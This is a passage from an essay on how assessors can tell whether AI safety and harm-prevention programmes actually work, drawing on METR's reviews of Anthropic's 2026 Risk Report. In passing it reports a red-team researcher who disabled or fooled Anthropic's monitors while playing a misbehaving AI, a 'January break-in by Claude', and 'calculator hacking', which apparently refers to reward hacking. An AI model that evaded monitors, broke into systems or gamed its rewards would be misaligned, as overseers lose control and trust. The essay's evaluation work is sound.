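The arithmetic supports this objection when harms are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a serious accident happens in 2% of years under a programme that changes nothing and in 1% of years under one that works. The chance of ten years without an accident is then 82% under the first and 90% under the second. Starting from even odds, ten such years raise the chance that the programme works to only 53%, so an accident-free record can be almost as uninformative as a complete file.

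Prevention usually leaves other traces, though, if someone records them. Staff can log the near misses they caught and the releases they cancelled. Amsterdam never fully adopted its welfare tool, so there was no lasting harm to count, but its pilot results and its decision to stop are good evidence that its checks could change what the city did. A comparison group can also reveal prevention.

### When nobody can wait for the outcome

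If an AI system could help cause a catastrophe, its developer has to judge the safeguards before one happens and can't wait for outcome data. Supporters of detailed safety documents reasonably argue that a written case for the safeguards is then the best evidence available.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is such a document. It considers, among other things, whether the company's models might do catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended, a problem known as misalignment. Anthropic judged this risk to be low based on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible harms.

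Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

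The difference matters because capabilities are likely to grow. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, that tries to, and that gets past the safeguards:

risk = *P*(able) × *P*(tries, if able) × *P*(safeguards fail, if it tries)

With invented values of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5, the risk is 1 in 20,000. If the next model has a 0.5 chance of being able to cause the catastrophe and the other two values stay the same, the risk rises to 1 in 40. Nobody would have seen any harm from the earlier model, even though its safeguards would have failed half the time. A year without harm from a weak model is therefore little evidence of how well the same safeguards would contain a strong one.

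METR's agreement was fairly weak evidence because the reviewers weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they kept all their conclusions.

The reviewers had access to the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

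METR later had much more access when it reviewed a different section of the report, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such thresholds are supposed to prompt action before harm occurs, and they can't do that reliably if people who have studied the evidence are unsure whether a model has crossed one.

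A developer can help answer these questions by testing its safeguards directly and measuring how often they fail. Neither outcome data nor a longer report can settle the questions in time.

### Observations that would separate the two

Four kinds of observation should be much more common in a programme that reduces harm than in one that only keeps records.

**Recorded forecast errors.** A complete list of forecasts should include some misses. If the benefits office makes 20 independent forecasts, each with a range it expects to be right 80% of the time, about four should miss, and the chance that none do is roughly 1%. A list with no misses would suggest that the ranges were too wide or that somebody left the misses out. OpenAI's researchers, for example, published their large forecast error on calculator hacking.

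An assessor can look for decisions that the organisation reversed because of its monitoring, by asking for every result that crossed a threshold and what the organisation did afterwards. The share of bad results that led to a reversal is a better measure than the total number of reversals, because an organisation that tests carefully before release will have fewer bad results to act on. Dates help show whether the monitoring caused the reversal. If a benefits office withdrew an AI tool two days after its own monitoring results crossed the threshold, the monitoring was probably the cause, but if it withdrew the tool two days after a newspaper story, it was probably responding to the story.

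**Planted faults.** The office could add 50 invented claims to its reviewers' queue, each made to look like a legitimate claim wrongly flagged as suspicious. If the reviewers clear 40, they catch about 80% of wrong flags, with a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 90%. The reviewers mustn't know which claims are invented, and no real payment should depend on them. The Comptroller's test calls worked similarly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes a researcher who played a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Monitoring the researcher's notes, however, would have exposed the plan almost immediately.

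Planted faults are particularly useful for rare harms because the office can create as many as it needs, though real faults may be harder to spot.

**The share of problems found internally.** Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents in the news-based study of AI failures, but such a database can't include faults that companies fixed quietly. An organisation can get a better figure by having an outside team search the same records independently. If the internal team finds *a* problems, the outsiders find *b* and both find *c* of the same ones, the estimated total is:

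total = *a* × *b* ÷ *c*

Suppose the benefits office finds 40 wrongly stopped payments, outsiders find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The office found two-thirds of the outsiders' cases. If it also found about two-thirds of all cases, the total is about 60, and about ten remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones.

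Credit for a discovery can be hard to assign. Anthropic's own staff found the January break-in by Claude, but they might not have looked there without METR's outside review.

Organisations could learn to imitate all of these signs. If assessors began to reward recorded forecast errors, an organisation whose programme changes nothing could make a few trivial forecasts, get one wrong on purpose and announce a small correction. If this raised the 0.05 in the earlier table to 0.40, the same evidence would give a 60% chance that the programme works, down from 92%. Assessors can make imitation harder by keeping a dated copy of each forecast before release, choosing some of the forecast topics themselves and checking the results against data outside the organisation's control, such as court records or a survey of claimants.

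The benefits office could give an assessor most of this evidence without revealing how its tool works. It would need to provide its dated forecasts, its counts, a list of threshold crossings with the decisions that followed, and the results of one planted test. If the office has run the tool for several years and has no case in which a result changed a decision, the assessor should be more doubtful, as in the last row of the table. If the programme is only three months old, staff may not have had time to discover that they were wrong.
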